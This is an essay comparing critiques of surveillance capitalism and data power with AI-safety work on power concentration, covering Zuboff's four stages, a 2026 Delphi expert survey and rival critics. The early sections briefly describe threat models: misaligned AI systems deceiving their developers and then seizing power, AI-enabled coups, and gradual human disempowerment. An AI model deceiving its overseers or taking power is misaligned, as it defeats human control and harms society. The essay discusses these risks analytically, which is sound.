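# Surveillance capitalism, data power and the argument that AI could concentrate power catastrophically

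## Two literatures on digital power and what each fears

Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to an economic order in which firms take people's experience as free raw material, turn it into data, and use the data to predict and shape their behavior. Hers is the best-known idea in a body of criticism, most of it from 2014 to 2022, about data power, or the power over people that comes from collecting and analyzing data about them. Since about 2022, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have built a second body of work on AI power concentration, in which a small group gains most decision-making power by controlling advanced AI. They also study the possibility that people in general lose control of society and no human group gains it.

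Writers in both camps discuss many of the same companies. Google, for example, is a central case for Zuboff and also trains some of the most capable AI systems. The two camps disagree about why such companies are dangerous and how bad things could get. The question is what the catastrophic argument adds to the older critique besides larger scale and more powerful machines.

### Platforms, advertising and prediction

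A platform is an online service that connects groups who want something from each other and sets the terms on which they meet. Amazon's marketplace does this for buyers and sellers, and Facebook does it for friends, publishers and advertisers. Because the exchanges happen on the platform's computers, its owner can record them, along with much that users never meant to share, such as how long they paused over a photograph.

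Many platforms charge users nothing and earn their money from advertisers, who often pay only when somebody clicks. The platform's average revenue each time it shows an ad is then the chance of a click times the price per click. Suppose a shoe shop pays $2 a click. If one viewer in 1,000 clicks, each showing earns 0.2 cents. If the platform can pick out viewers of whom one in 100 will click, each showing earns 2 cents, ten times as much. Following Zuboff, *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) concludes that these firms grow more profitable the more data they take in. That holds only as long as extra data keep improving the predictions of who will click.

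The number used for this selection is a machine-learning prediction. Engineers start with a large file of past cases, each recording that someone saw an ad, what the platform knew about that person, and whether they clicked. A program adjusts the weights in a formula until its outputs fit those results as closely as possible. The engineers then apply the formula to a new person and get a probability that they will click, say 1.3%. This requires no theory of why people buy shoes. The probability can't settle whether this particular person will click, but it only has to be right on average over millions of people.

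The systems that worry safety researchers grew out of the same technique. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is first trained to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. Frontier AI systems, the most capable at a given time, now write and test software, do research in mathematics and science, and work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They still make mistakes, and developers' methods of controlling them are imperfect. The important change for the argument about power is from formulas that estimate what people will do to programs that do work people would otherwise have done.

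### Two meanings of power

Power can mean getting people to act as you wish. A supermarket manager who puts sweets beside the checkout has a little of this power, because some customers buy sweets they had not planned to buy. Power can also mean getting things done without people's cooperation. A farmer who buys a combine harvester no longer needs forty neighbors to help with the harvest, so it no longer matters much whether they like the farmer or think the wages are fair.

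Data power is mostly the supermarket's kind of power. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, centers on the farmer's kind, which it calls "the power to get stuff done". Hadshar's examples are the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb and employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. Anyone who attempts something on that scale has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable. With enough capable AI systems, a small group could do it without having to convince all those people.

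Most real cases will mix the two. 80,000 Hours also lists two ways of steering people among the ways a small group might gain an advantage: persuasion campaigns, and AI advisers biased toward the firms that built them. But steering people is useful only while their actions matter, as they do for an advertising platform that needs people to click. Those in power depend on other people for data, money, labor or cooperation, which gives those people some leverage. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether this dependence would survive advanced AI.

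### Three outcomes, and two degrees of disaster

Safety researchers have three different outcomes in mind when they write about a loss of power to AI.

- People use AI to take power. The clearest case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state with AI systems in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need.
- AI systems take power themselves. They pursue goals that their developers did not intend (researchers call such systems misaligned), and people fail to stop them.
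- Humans lose influence and no one takes it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe businesses, governments and cultural institutions replacing people with AI under ordinary competitive pressure, until human wishes no longer have much effect on any of them.

A remedy for one outcome can fail to help with another, or make it worse. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would not seize power for itself, but it would be useful to someone plotting a coup. According to Kulveit and colleagues, obedience would not prevent gradual disempowerment either, because each system could do what its operators asked while the economy as a whole drifted away from serving people.

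These outcomes are easy to confuse with a common way of sorting risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic risks that arise from the way AI fits into society. It puts power concentration under systemic risks, next to mass unemployment, because a few people could end up with most of the power without anybody having planned it.

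Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ. For Grey and Segerie, a catastrophic risk affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover, either because it goes extinct or because it permanently loses most of its future potential. A stable totalitarian regime that no one could ever remove would qualify, even if nobody died. It would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe, at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so percentages from different works cannot be compared directly.

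*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues briefly that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. This burden falls mainly on the safety researchers, because a critic of surveillance capitalism can hold that it wrongs people today without claiming anything about whether the harm is permanent.

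### How the two literatures developed

Zuboff was using the phrase "surveillance capitalism" by 2014 and published *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in 2019. That year, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compared the collection of data with the colonial seizure of land, and the legal scholar Julie Cohen examined how law had helped platforms to treat data as something they were free to take. In 2021 the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argued that data about one person matter largely for what they reveal about others.

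Work on existential risk is older than this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of such risks already included a slow erosion of human values. But the AI-safety texts from 2022 and 2023 that Kulveit and colleagues take as typical of the field concern misaligned systems that might deceive their developers for a time and then act abruptly. Their own paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower path to catastrophe in January 2025. Hadshar, who published the first version of the 80,000 Hours profile that April and updated it in December, knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, at a handful of organizations. By June 2026 a closely related risk ranked near the top in a large expert survey.

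### The 2026 Delphi study

That survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked or published on AI risk, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 people completed all three. The questions covered 24 risks, and for each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

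"Power centralization" scored 3.47 on the five-point scale, fourth among the 24 risks. The three risks above it tied at 3.49, so its exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new AI-specific measures, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 11%. In a separate question, all participants, whatever their expertise, chose up to three risks that worried them most. Power centralization was the second most common choice, at 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

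The 18% covers more than the chance of an AI-enabled coup. The category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its definition included increased social inequality. The severity scale counted "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic, but also a financial loss of $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equally bad. In written comments, one expert pointed out that the ten largest companies had come to make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and another expected big AI companies to squeeze out start-ups. Both are worries about monopoly that don't depend on a theory of existential risk. Surveillance fell partly under another category, together with disinformation, although the severity scale also counted a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic.

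The experts reached consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to this risk, with consensus defined as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median. Saeri and colleagues did not apply that test to severity, for which participants gave probability distributions instead of single scores. The experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophic outcome was, and they disagreed more about power centralization than about risks like cybercrime, which have a track record to base estimates on. Only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in power centralization. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. The study is decent evidence that people who work on AI risk take concentrated power seriously, but it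 is weak as a forecast.

### Three senses of "precursor"

One participant in the study imagined the three largest AI companies gaining power from a critical mass of data and selling that data to a government for surveillance. A critic of the internet economy could have written nearly the same thing in 2019. Because of resemblances like this, the older work might be called a precursor of the newer. That could mean that it influenced the newer work, anticipated its arguments, or describes the same thing. The following sections test all three possibilities, since the answers can differ.

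Citations and collaborations so far show little evidence of influence between the two literatures. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Just 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. AI ethics is also related to, but distinct from, the data-power critique, much of which appeared in books and law reviews that the study does not cover. The reference list of *Gradual Disempowerment* is more direct evidence, though from a single paper. It includes nothing by Zuboff, Couldry, Cohen or Viljoen,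 but it does include Mireille Hildebrandt on smart technologies and law, Tarleton Gillespie on algorithms, and Steven Feldstein on digital repression. Missing citations cannot rule out influence, because ideas also spread without being cited.

Grey and Segerie argue that the loss of privacy could speed up the concentration of power, because with more data about individuals, companies and governments can predict and persuade them better and so strengthen their control. The data critics had been making a similar argument for years, though Grey and Segerie may have reached it independently. Comparing the two arguments step by step would show how far they overlap and where they diverge.

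The boldest reading is that both literatures describe a single phenomenon. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on Zuboff to present current AI development as the latest phase of surveillance capitalism. If this view is right, the catastrophic framing gives a new name to an existing danger, and strict limits on collecting personal data should reduce that danger substantially. The view is hardest to apply to a company that holds no data about the public but owns AI systems able to do the work of a million people.

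## Zuboff's account: turning behavior into data, predictions and control

Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for one particular way of making money, not simply for the fact that technology companies are large or that they watch people, though she thinks both are true. Firms could give up this way of making money and still keep their computers. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, an article she published in 2019, the same year as her book, calls economics the puppet master and technology the puppet. If she is right, an AI system is dangerous mainly because of the business that runs it.

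### From experience to sale

Suppose a woman types "knee hurts after running" into a search engine at six in the morning, skips two results and opens the third. The search company now has a record of something she might have told nobody. It can use part of that record to improve its service, for example by ranking the first two results lower for everybody if many people skip them. Zuboff writes that when a company uses data only in this way, the value people create comes back to them as better search, and the company has nothing left over to sell.

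The same record can also help predict whether the woman will buy a knee brace this week. Data beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service is *behavioral surplus*, and much of it is data people don't know they are giving away. In *Caveat Usor*, a later essay, Zuboff mentions the exclamation points in a post and the color saturation of a photo. One record can both improve search and predict purchases, so identifying the surplus requires knowing how the company uses the data.

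Machine learning turns the surplus into *prediction products*, which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later. In 2016 Facebook described a system that took in trillions of data points a day and made more than 6 million predictions a second. Other businesses buy these products in *behavioral futures markets*, chiefly the automated auctions for advertising space. As a web page loads, an auction company sends out a description of the person about to see it, and advertisers bid to show that person an ad. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, cites an estimate by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that these auctions expose the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times.

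"Futures" is a loose metaphor here. In a wheat futures market, someone promises to deliver wheat in March. An advertiser in one of these auctions buys the chance to show an ad, at a price that reflects the odds of a click, without any promise about how anyone will behave.

Zuboff argues that the product is the prediction and that users are the source of its raw material, so she rejects the popular slogan that people who use free services are "the product". She thinks selling predictions changes the relationship between business and the public. Henry Ford needed workers who could afford his cars, whereas a firm that sells predictions about people needs them mainly to keep producing data.

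### Google's turn to advertising

Google at first treated its search logs as waste, then learned to use them to improve its search engine. It still had no good way to make money when the dot-com boom collapsed, and by 2001 its investors were growing impatient. At the time, advertisers chose which search terms their ads appeared beside. Google's engineers then used the logs to predict the click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it, so that the company could match ads to searches itself. For Zuboff, this was when data left over from a service became the raw material of a different business.

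In 2003 Google researchers applied for a patent on generating information about users for targeted advertising. Zuboff points out that their application explained how a system could infer a person's profile even if the person had withheld details for privacy. Google's leaders said little about this in public. Douglas Edwards, a former executive, recalled that the co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004, the year it first sold shares to the public. Zuboff calls this increase the "surveillance dividend".

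The revenue figures are weaker evidence than they look. They cover the whole company in years when many more people were coming online. Google had also begun to auction its ad space, and Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, credited the auctions with showing the company what business it was in. Matching a shoe ad to a search for shoes takes little knowledge of the person searching. The 2003 patent application describes something more intrusive, but an application shows what engineers had worked out, not what the company was running. Zuboff has good grounds for writing that Google put people's data to a new use without asking and preferred them not to notice, but she doesn't show how much of the $3.2 billion came from knowing about individual users.

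The method spread partly because people changed jobs. Sheryl Sandberg, who had run Google's online advertising, joined Facebook in 2008 and built a similar business there. In 2018, Zuboff recounts, Ford's chief executive Jim Hackett described the 100 million people in Ford vehicles as a source of data the company could make money from.

### Why it pays to change behavior

The shoe shop in the earlier example pays a platform $2 a click. If each viewer has a 1% chance of clicking, the platform can expect to earn $20 from 1,000 views. If it uses its data to choose 1,000 viewers with a 1.5% chance, it can expect to earn $30. The extra $10 comes from finding people who were already more likely to click, without changing anyone's behavior.

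Once a platform has found the viewers most likely to click each ad, though, better predictions add little, and it can earn more per view only by making people more likely to click. Suppose it goes back to the first 1,000 viewers and shows them the ad late in the evening, when they are tired, and 1.5% of them click. It earns $30 again, but this time five people have clicked who otherwise would not have. If it picks the likelier group and also raises their probability of clicking from 1.5% to 2%, it earns $40.

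Zuboff uses the term *economies of action* for the gains firms make by changing people's behavior. She argues that competition pushes firms toward these gains in stages. They first seek more data (economies of scale) and then more kinds of data (economies of scope), which is why they moved from search boxes into phones, cars and bedrooms and began to analyze voices and faces. Eventually they learn that the most reliable way to predict behavior is to shape it. Her examples include Pokémon Go, a phone game whose makers led players toward restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

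Zuboff thinks firms try to influence people because their customers want certainty. A plainer motive seems to be that advertisers want clicks and sales. If a platform knows that someone will never click on a shoe ad, it has a perfect prediction, but the shoe shop will pay nothing to reach that person. This motive helps her case, because the incentive to influence people exists even if nobody can come close to guaranteeing what they will do.

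### The four stages

By 2022, Zuboff's account had shifted from commerce to politics. She divides the two decades since Google's discovery into four stages, each of which sets up the next. At every stage, firms find a new way to profit, take over decisions that people or public institutions used to make, and harm society in new ways.

| Stage | Economic operation | Governing function | Social harm |
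|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scale | Recording behavior secretly and in bulk | Deciding who may know what about a person | Lost privacy and widespread false information |
| 2. Learning | Gathering AI, computing power and scientists in a few firms | Deciding what society finds out and who learns of it | Firms know far more about people than people can know themselves |
| 3. Action | Steering behavior from a distance | Governing how individuals and groups behave | A public reality arranged for profit |
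| 4. Domination | Using control of digital infrastructure against governments | Setting the terms on which governments govern | People trust private systems in place of one another and public institutions |

Stage one concerns rights that people never had to write down. Zuboff's example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Searches for his name kept bringing up an old notice about the foreclosure of his home. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a "right to be forgotten" in his case against Google. Zuboff sees a single right in the case, the right to know about a man's past, which the court took from Google and gave back to him. Commentators saw a clash between privacy and the public's right to know. Zuboff's description leaves out everybody else who might search for his name, even though they lose something under the ruling.

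Zuboff places false information in the same stage because a platform that collects behavior in bulk gains equally from clicks on true and false content. If false content attracts more clicks, the platform gains more from it.

In stage two, firms need machine learning to get value out of the data. Their predictions improve with more data, so the firms that collected the most pull further ahead. Zuboff relies on Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, who found in 2021 that AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that size helped those companies learn faster. The same companies bought promising start-ups and hired scientists away from universities. In 2016, 57% of new American computer science PhDs took jobs in industry, and 11% became tenure-track faculty. Zuboff worries that a few firms then decide which questions are studied and also own the answers. She quotes an academic who said that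 a university might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might study whether people who post sad things use the product for longer.

Zuboff calls the harm epistemic inequality, the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. It puts governments at a disadvantage too. In 2018 the US Congress set up a commission on AI and national security, chaired by Schmidt. Of the 13 members besides Schmidt and the vice-chair, 11 were technology executives. In its interim report the next year, the commission wrote that the government depended on the commercial sector, while the AI industry had little need for government business.

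Automation plays a smaller part in Zuboff's account. Citing the economist Daron Acemoglu, she writes that firms use AI to cut labor costs more than they should, but she treats this as an effect of unequal knowledge. AI-safety researchers who worry about concentrated power give automation a much larger role.

In the 2022 paper, Zuboff writes that the large companies' dominance of AI "wholly depends" on their advantage in secretly collected human data, so abolishing the collection would reverse it. Her own evidence casts doubt on "wholly", because it includes microchips, data centers, undersea cables, acquisitions and scarce scientists, all of which a rich company could keep after a ban. The claim also fits poorly with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nine days after the paper came out on November 21, 2022. ChatGPT's underlying model had learned mainly from written text, not from records of what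 people clicked.

Stage three applies economies of action to whole societies. In 2018 Facebook redesigned its News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. It scored posts on their comments, shares and emoji reactions, and showed high-scoring posts to more people. Angry and divisive posts scored well. Political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe complained that the change had made politics worse and that they were now publishing far more negative material. The parties had adapted to a change in which posts got an audience, so Facebook did not need a detailed profile of any politician to bring this about.

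For stage four, Zuboff turns to the Covid-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, 130 scientists from eight European countries were designing a system for phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person and share some data with health authorities. Such apps have to keep Bluetooth running in the background, which they could not do well unless Apple and Google changed their operating systems. In April the two companies announced their own system, which kept the data on people's phones, an approach many privacy researchers preferred. France, Germany, Italy and Spain asked Apple to support their design as well, and Apple refused. Germany gave up on the design, and most of the European Union followed. France went ahead with its app, but fewer people used it than its government had hoped. In the United States, government auditors later found little evidence that apps using the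 Apple-Google system had slowed the disease.

This is a striking case of private power over elected governments, but it fits poorly with a theory about data. Apple and Google prevailed because they controlled the operating systems, and their system gave health authorities less data than the rival design would have. Zuboff answers that whoever controls an operating system can change the terms at any time and start collecting data. That is true, but it means that the power comes from controlling the operating system and that collecting data is only one way to use it.

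### Instrumentarian power and the right to the future tense

Critics often call this "digital totalitarianism", but Zuboff thinks they are mistaken. Totalitarian rulers used terror and wanted their subjects to believe as well as obey. *Instrumentarian power* works through devices that monitor people and adjust what they see, their rewards and their choices. It requires no violence or doctrine. A restaurant that pays for visits from Pokémon Go players doesn't care why they come or what they believe.

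Zuboff traces this outlook to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that a science of people should study only measurable behavior. A shop or a political campaign can also pay to use this power for a few weeks. She most fears that states and companies will combine their versions of it.

In her 2019 book, Zuboff says people lose the *right to the future tense*, which is roughly the ability to say "I will" and mean it, without someone else having secretly arranged the outcome of the plan or promise. One of her examples is a car that a company can switch off remotely when an insurance payment is late. Under an ordinary contract, the driver decides whether to pay, and one who doesn't can explain, bargain or go to court. With a remote switch, the company can stop the car before the driver can do any of this. Zuboff counts the right to the future tense among the rights that nobody needed to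 put into law until somebody threatened them. Following the philosopher John Searle, she gives the right to breathe as an example of a right that nobody has yet had to declare.

### Does prediction amount to control?

Zuboff moves quickly from firms that predict behavior to firms that control it. A skeptic can fairly object that prediction and control are different, since astronomers predict eclipses without having any influence over the moon.

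Prediction and influence also require different knowledge. To predict a sale, a platform needs to estimate the chance that a person will buy after seeing an ad. To know whether the ad influences that person, it also needs to estimate the chance that they would have bought without it, and compare the two. For example, a regular customer might have a 30% chance of buying with or without the ad, while a stranger's chance might rise from 1% to 3% after seeing it. A platform that targets the most likely buyers would show the ad to the regular customer, even though the ad would influence only the stranger.

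Zuboff's answer is that platforms constantly run experiments in which they show different versions of a page or message to different groups and compare what people do. A well-run experiment directly measures how much the change affects behavior, so her step from prediction to influence has some basis. But for the size of that influence, she relies heavily on people whose job is to produce it. The chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain told her, "You can make people do things with this technology," then added that it might be just 5% of people. If the chain had 10 million customers, that would be 500,000 people, which is a lot, but the other 9.5 million would act as they would have anyway.

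Her main political example has a similar weakness. Channel 4 News, a British program that obtained files from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, reported that the campaign marked 3.5 million Black Americans for "deterrence" and used Facebook ads to discourage them from voting. Black turnout fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, and Zuboff concludes that surveillance capitalism "tipped the scales for Trump". Yet a *Washington Post* analysis that she cites found a drop of 5.3 percentage points in swing states, where the campaign was said to have focused its targeting, and 4.3 points elsewhere. The ads might explain that one-point difference, but swing states also differed from other states in many other ways. Barack Obama's absence from the ballot is an obvious reason for a fall everywhere. In one Milwaukee precinct, only 206 of the 636 people marked for deterrence voted, but turnout would have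 been about as low if the campaign had marked people who were already unlikely to vote.

So the incentive to influence people is well established, and it's plausible that platforms can shift what some people in a large population do. Experiments on influence would have to measure how many. Zuboff has not shown that firms can control particular individuals, except where a firm directly controls a device they use, as with the car.

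### Why Zuboff wants abolition

Zuboff wants governments to outlaw the secret, large-scale extraction of data about people and to treat it as theft. She argues that the later harms grow out of this extraction, so remedies that address only those harms leave the cause in place. A platform that hires moderators to take down false posts will still spread new ones as long as it profits from engagement. A ban on extraction would remove the data, much of the money and much of the reason to steer people, without requiring officials to judge what anyone may say. She is confident that people can undo the system they built, and she welcomed the European Union's 2022 laws on digital services and markets as a beginning.

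Zuboff's best evidence against milder rules is a 2021 document by Facebook's own privacy engineers. They compared the data in the company's systems to ink poured into a lake, and warned that they could not confidently promise regulators that particular data would not be used for a particular purpose. The systems drew on about 6,000 tables of data to produce a single fact for the advertising models, such as whether a user had moved to another city. Zuboff doesn't think asking for consent is enough either. She cites two University of London scholars who worked out that the buyer of one Nest home thermostat, with its connected devices and apps, would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

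She compares extraction to child labor, where nobody would think of regulating how many hours a five-year-old may work in a factory. But Britain did something very close to that with the Factory Act of 1833, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to nine hours a day. Later laws raised the minimum age. Facebook's engineers thought they could rebuild their data systems given several years. These examples don't prove that regulating data would work, but they suggest that strict rules can lead to abolition as well as delay it.

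A ban would also have to distinguish extracting behavioral surplus from improving a service, and the idea of behavioral surplus doesn't make that distinction clear. A music service that studies what keeps people listening may be doing either or both, and lawmakers would have to decide such cases use by use. Even a complete ban on extraction would leave some of the power that Zuboff describes in place. Apple could turn away four European governments in April 2020 because it controlled the iPhone's operating system, and it would have had that control under such a ban.

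## Other explanations of the power that data gives

Apple's control of the iPhone is hard to explain with any theory that traces the power of technology companies to data alone. Many critics of those companies never held such a theory. Viljoen notes in *Data as Property?* that some worry more about information and others more about capitalism. They also disagree about law, privacy and monopoly, and some of their remedies would interfere with each other.

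### Taking data, and the law that permits it

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, call the present system *data colonialism*. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they argue that European empires grew rich by treating other people's land and labor as theirs to take, and that companies now treat human life the same way by turning it into data. From 1513, Spanish conquistadors read out the Requerimiento, a demand for submission, to people who knew no Spanish. Couldry and Mejias compare this to the terms of service that hardly anyone reads.

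Couldry and Mejias's account covers more than advertising. It includes a warehouse that times each worker's movements and an insurer that sets prices by its customers' step counts, because both turn life into data. Viljoen's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* quotes their view that this attempt to make lives into "inputs for the generation of profit" is part of how capitalism is changing. Data lets a company reorganize work and daily life to yield more profit, and the company's power depends on people generally accepting that life is a free resource. A ban on targeted ads would not change most of this. Couldry and Mejias want a change of outlook more than a policy, with people rejecting the idea that their lives are free to take.

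One objection is that colonial conquest killed and enslaved people, while using a step counter does not. Couldry and Mejias accept this difference and say they are comparing what the two systems are for, not how violent they are. I think a harder problem for their comparison is that data is unlike land.

When a company copies someone's step count, that person still has the data, whereas a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it. The person does lose a say in how the company uses the copy, but the colonial comparison doesn't explain why having the copy gives the company power.

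Julie Cohen explains this power through law. Nobody owns the fact that a woman's knee hurts after running, but if she types it into a search engine, the company stores the record on its servers under terms of use that she accepted. Trade-secret law lets the company refuse to show outsiders how it uses the record, and other rules help it stop rivals from copying its files in bulk. Together these rules let it shut others out almost as an owner could. Cohen calls this "a quiet revolution in the legal status of data" (quoted in Viljoen 2021, *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*). Cohen also describes a growing set of legal immunities that strengthen private companies and leave ordinary people easier to exploit.

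Zuboff tends to describe companies moving into areas that the law had not reached, whereas Cohen argues that they built their power from ordinary parts of existing law, such as contracts. That makes the power easier to undo in principle, because courts and legislatures could change the rules it depends on, though reformers would face companies with long experience of getting the rules they want. Cohen wants new regulatory institutions because the existing ones date from an industrial economy.

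### Why refusing does not protect you

Privacy law mostly gives rights to the person the data came from. Viljoen thinks this approach doesn't address the main reason companies collect data, which is to learn about groups of people and apply the findings to everyone like them.

Suppose 100 members of a supermarket's loyalty scheme agree to say whether they smoke. The supermarket already knows what they buy. Of the 30 who regularly buy cigarette lighters, 24 smoke. Of the other 70, only 7 do. Maria, another member, buys lighters but declined to answer the question. A model trained on the 100 gives her an 80% chance of being a smoker (24 out of 30), compared with 10% if she didn't buy lighters. The supermarket can sell this estimate to a life insurer even though she never told it whether she smokes.

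None of the 100 could have protected her by withdrawing alone. If one of the smokers who buy lighters withdraws, the estimate only falls to 23 out of 29, or 79%. The supermarket needs enough people to answer, but each answer makes so little difference that no single member has much to bargain with.

The model does need some data about Maria. If she paid in cash and never showed her card, the best estimate of the chance that she smokes would be 31%, the share of smokers among all 100. The model will also be wrong about roughly one in five of the members who buy lighters, perhaps because they use them to light candles. Maria could be one of them and end up paying a smoker's premium even though she doesn't smoke.

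Viljoen calls the link between a person and the company collecting their data "vertical", and the links among people whose data reveal things about one another "horizontal". In her example, someone who sends a DNA sample to a genetic testing company also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it. Paying people for their data wouldn't fix this, because the money would go to the person who sent the sample.

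Viljoen therefore judges data collection mainly by whether it creates or worsens unjust relations between people. She objects to Clearview AI's use of face images in products for the police on grounds of inequality, which would remain even if everyone pictured had consented. By the same test, some collection is good, and a government might even require it. A welfare agency, for example, can't look after the worst-off without knowing who they are. She warns that Zuboff's picture of companies strip-mining people's inner lives leaves little room for such uses. Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions decide which data to collect and what to do with it.

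A majority could vote to profile a minority. Viljoen's standard of equality would rule that out, but somebody would have to enforce it against the majority, which individual rights have traditionally been used to do. Such rights need not rest on consent. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) treats personal data as an extension of the person, yet would prohibit some uses even where people had agreed to them. A ban on selling guesses about smoking would protect Maria whatever the other 100 chose. So Viljoen's argument is strongest against rights that each person can sign away.

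### Secrets as well as patterns

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that personal data gives power to whoever holds it, and that privacy lets the people the data describes keep some of that power. Following Bertrand Russell, she thinks power changes form the way energy does. For example, a company can turn data into money, and money into political influence.

She also thinks stored data is dangerous whatever its owner intends, because the next owner may be worse. One of her examples is the Second World War. The Netherlands had detailed population registers that recorded religion, and the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews there. In France, where the census had long since stopped asking about religion, they murdered about a quarter. The German occupation also differed between the two countries, but the registers did make people easier to find.

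The officials using those registers wanted names and addresses. A statistical pattern like the one about lighters would have been little use to them, or to a blackmailer. Data about one person can therefore give power over that person even if it predicts nothing about anybody else. Véliz agrees with Viljoen that privacy is a collective matter, but she wants to end personalized advertising and the trade in personal data, and to have far less data stored. That could conflict with Viljoen's remedy, because the welfare agency may need to keep records that Véliz would want deleted.

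### Morozov: ordinary capitalism

Evgeny Morozov, who writes about technology and politics, argued in a long 2019 essay that Zuboff has mistaken ordinary capitalism for something new. According to cristobalrn's *Capitalism's new clothes* (2021), a Spanish summary of the essay, he finds in her book a modest claim that Google and Facebook harm their users, and a bold claim that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, with a need for data that overrides older motives. He thinks that when her evidence for the bold claim runs out, Zuboff argues in a circle, explaining companies' data collection by the demands of surveillance capitalism and then citing that collection as proof of those demands.

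His own explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, want lasting profits. They try to outgrow their rivals, push costs onto other people and use political influence, and they collect data where it helps. Investors such as SoftBank kept funding Uber while it lost billions of dollars a year, which is easier to explain as an attempt to outlast competitors than as an attempt to collect data. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising. A wish for more sales explains both uses, though Zuboff would put them in different economic systems.

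Morozov, in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, also compares Google with Spotify, the music-streaming company. Both give people something free and show them ads. By his figures, Spotify lost $810 million in 2020, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Spotify had paid $10 billion for music licenses by 2018. Google pays nothing comparable to the publishers whose pages it indexes, and Morozov thinks this matters far more to its profits than user data does. He calls Zuboff's neglect of this free content "user-ism", a habit of seeing only what companies take from their users.

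The comparison explains why search is cheap to provide, but not why Google does so much better than other search engines, since Microsoft's Bing doesn't pay for most of the pages it indexes either. Possible explanations for Google's lead over Bing include data from its many users, better engineering, and deals that made Google the default search engine on phones.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that Zuboff's account explains why Google records searches by pointing to what advertisers pay for. The profit motive alone doesn't explain this, since a bakery wants profits too. Evidence could also count against her account. If it is right, a company that switches from subscriptions to targeted ads should start collecting more data about its users. Morozov's objection does damage the bold claim, however, and Uber is a fair counterexample to it.

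A Marxist can also accept much of what Zuboff says about users. *Surveillance Capitalism*, a philosophy paper, keeps her term and compares users' position with that of industrial workers in Marx. The economist Cédric Durand thinks large data holdings earn *rent*, which is income from controlling something that others need. Google gains more from a new set of data than a start-up would, so its lead tends to last. Morozov answers that Alphabet spent $27.5 billion on research and development in 2020, which a company that only collected rent would have no reason to do. But he concedes that Google's data holdings "merit a discussion of rent". Durand (2022) called Morozov's critique "salutary" in *Scouting capital's frontiers*.

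Morozov's view accounts for companies that change their business better than Zuboff's does. If profit is the motive, a company will move from advertising into cloud computing or AI when those are more profitable, and a ban on collecting behavioral data won't stop it. His own remedies are less definite. He wants social rights as well as individual ones, and an internet built on cooperation instead of profit. Zygmuntowski, who largely sides with him, proposes in *Surveil and Control* that users own platforms as cooperatives.

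### Doctorow: monopoly without mind control

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow shares Zuboff's alarm about the technology companies but thinks she believes too much of their advertising. Google and Facebook justify their high ad prices by saying the ads work. In *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, a post on his blog Pluralistic, Doctorow accuses them of misleading advertisers about how many ads they show and what the ads cost. He finds it odd that critics trust the same companies' boasts of controlling behavior. "Criti-hype", a term he takes from Lee Vinsel, means criticism that repeats its target's sales pitch.

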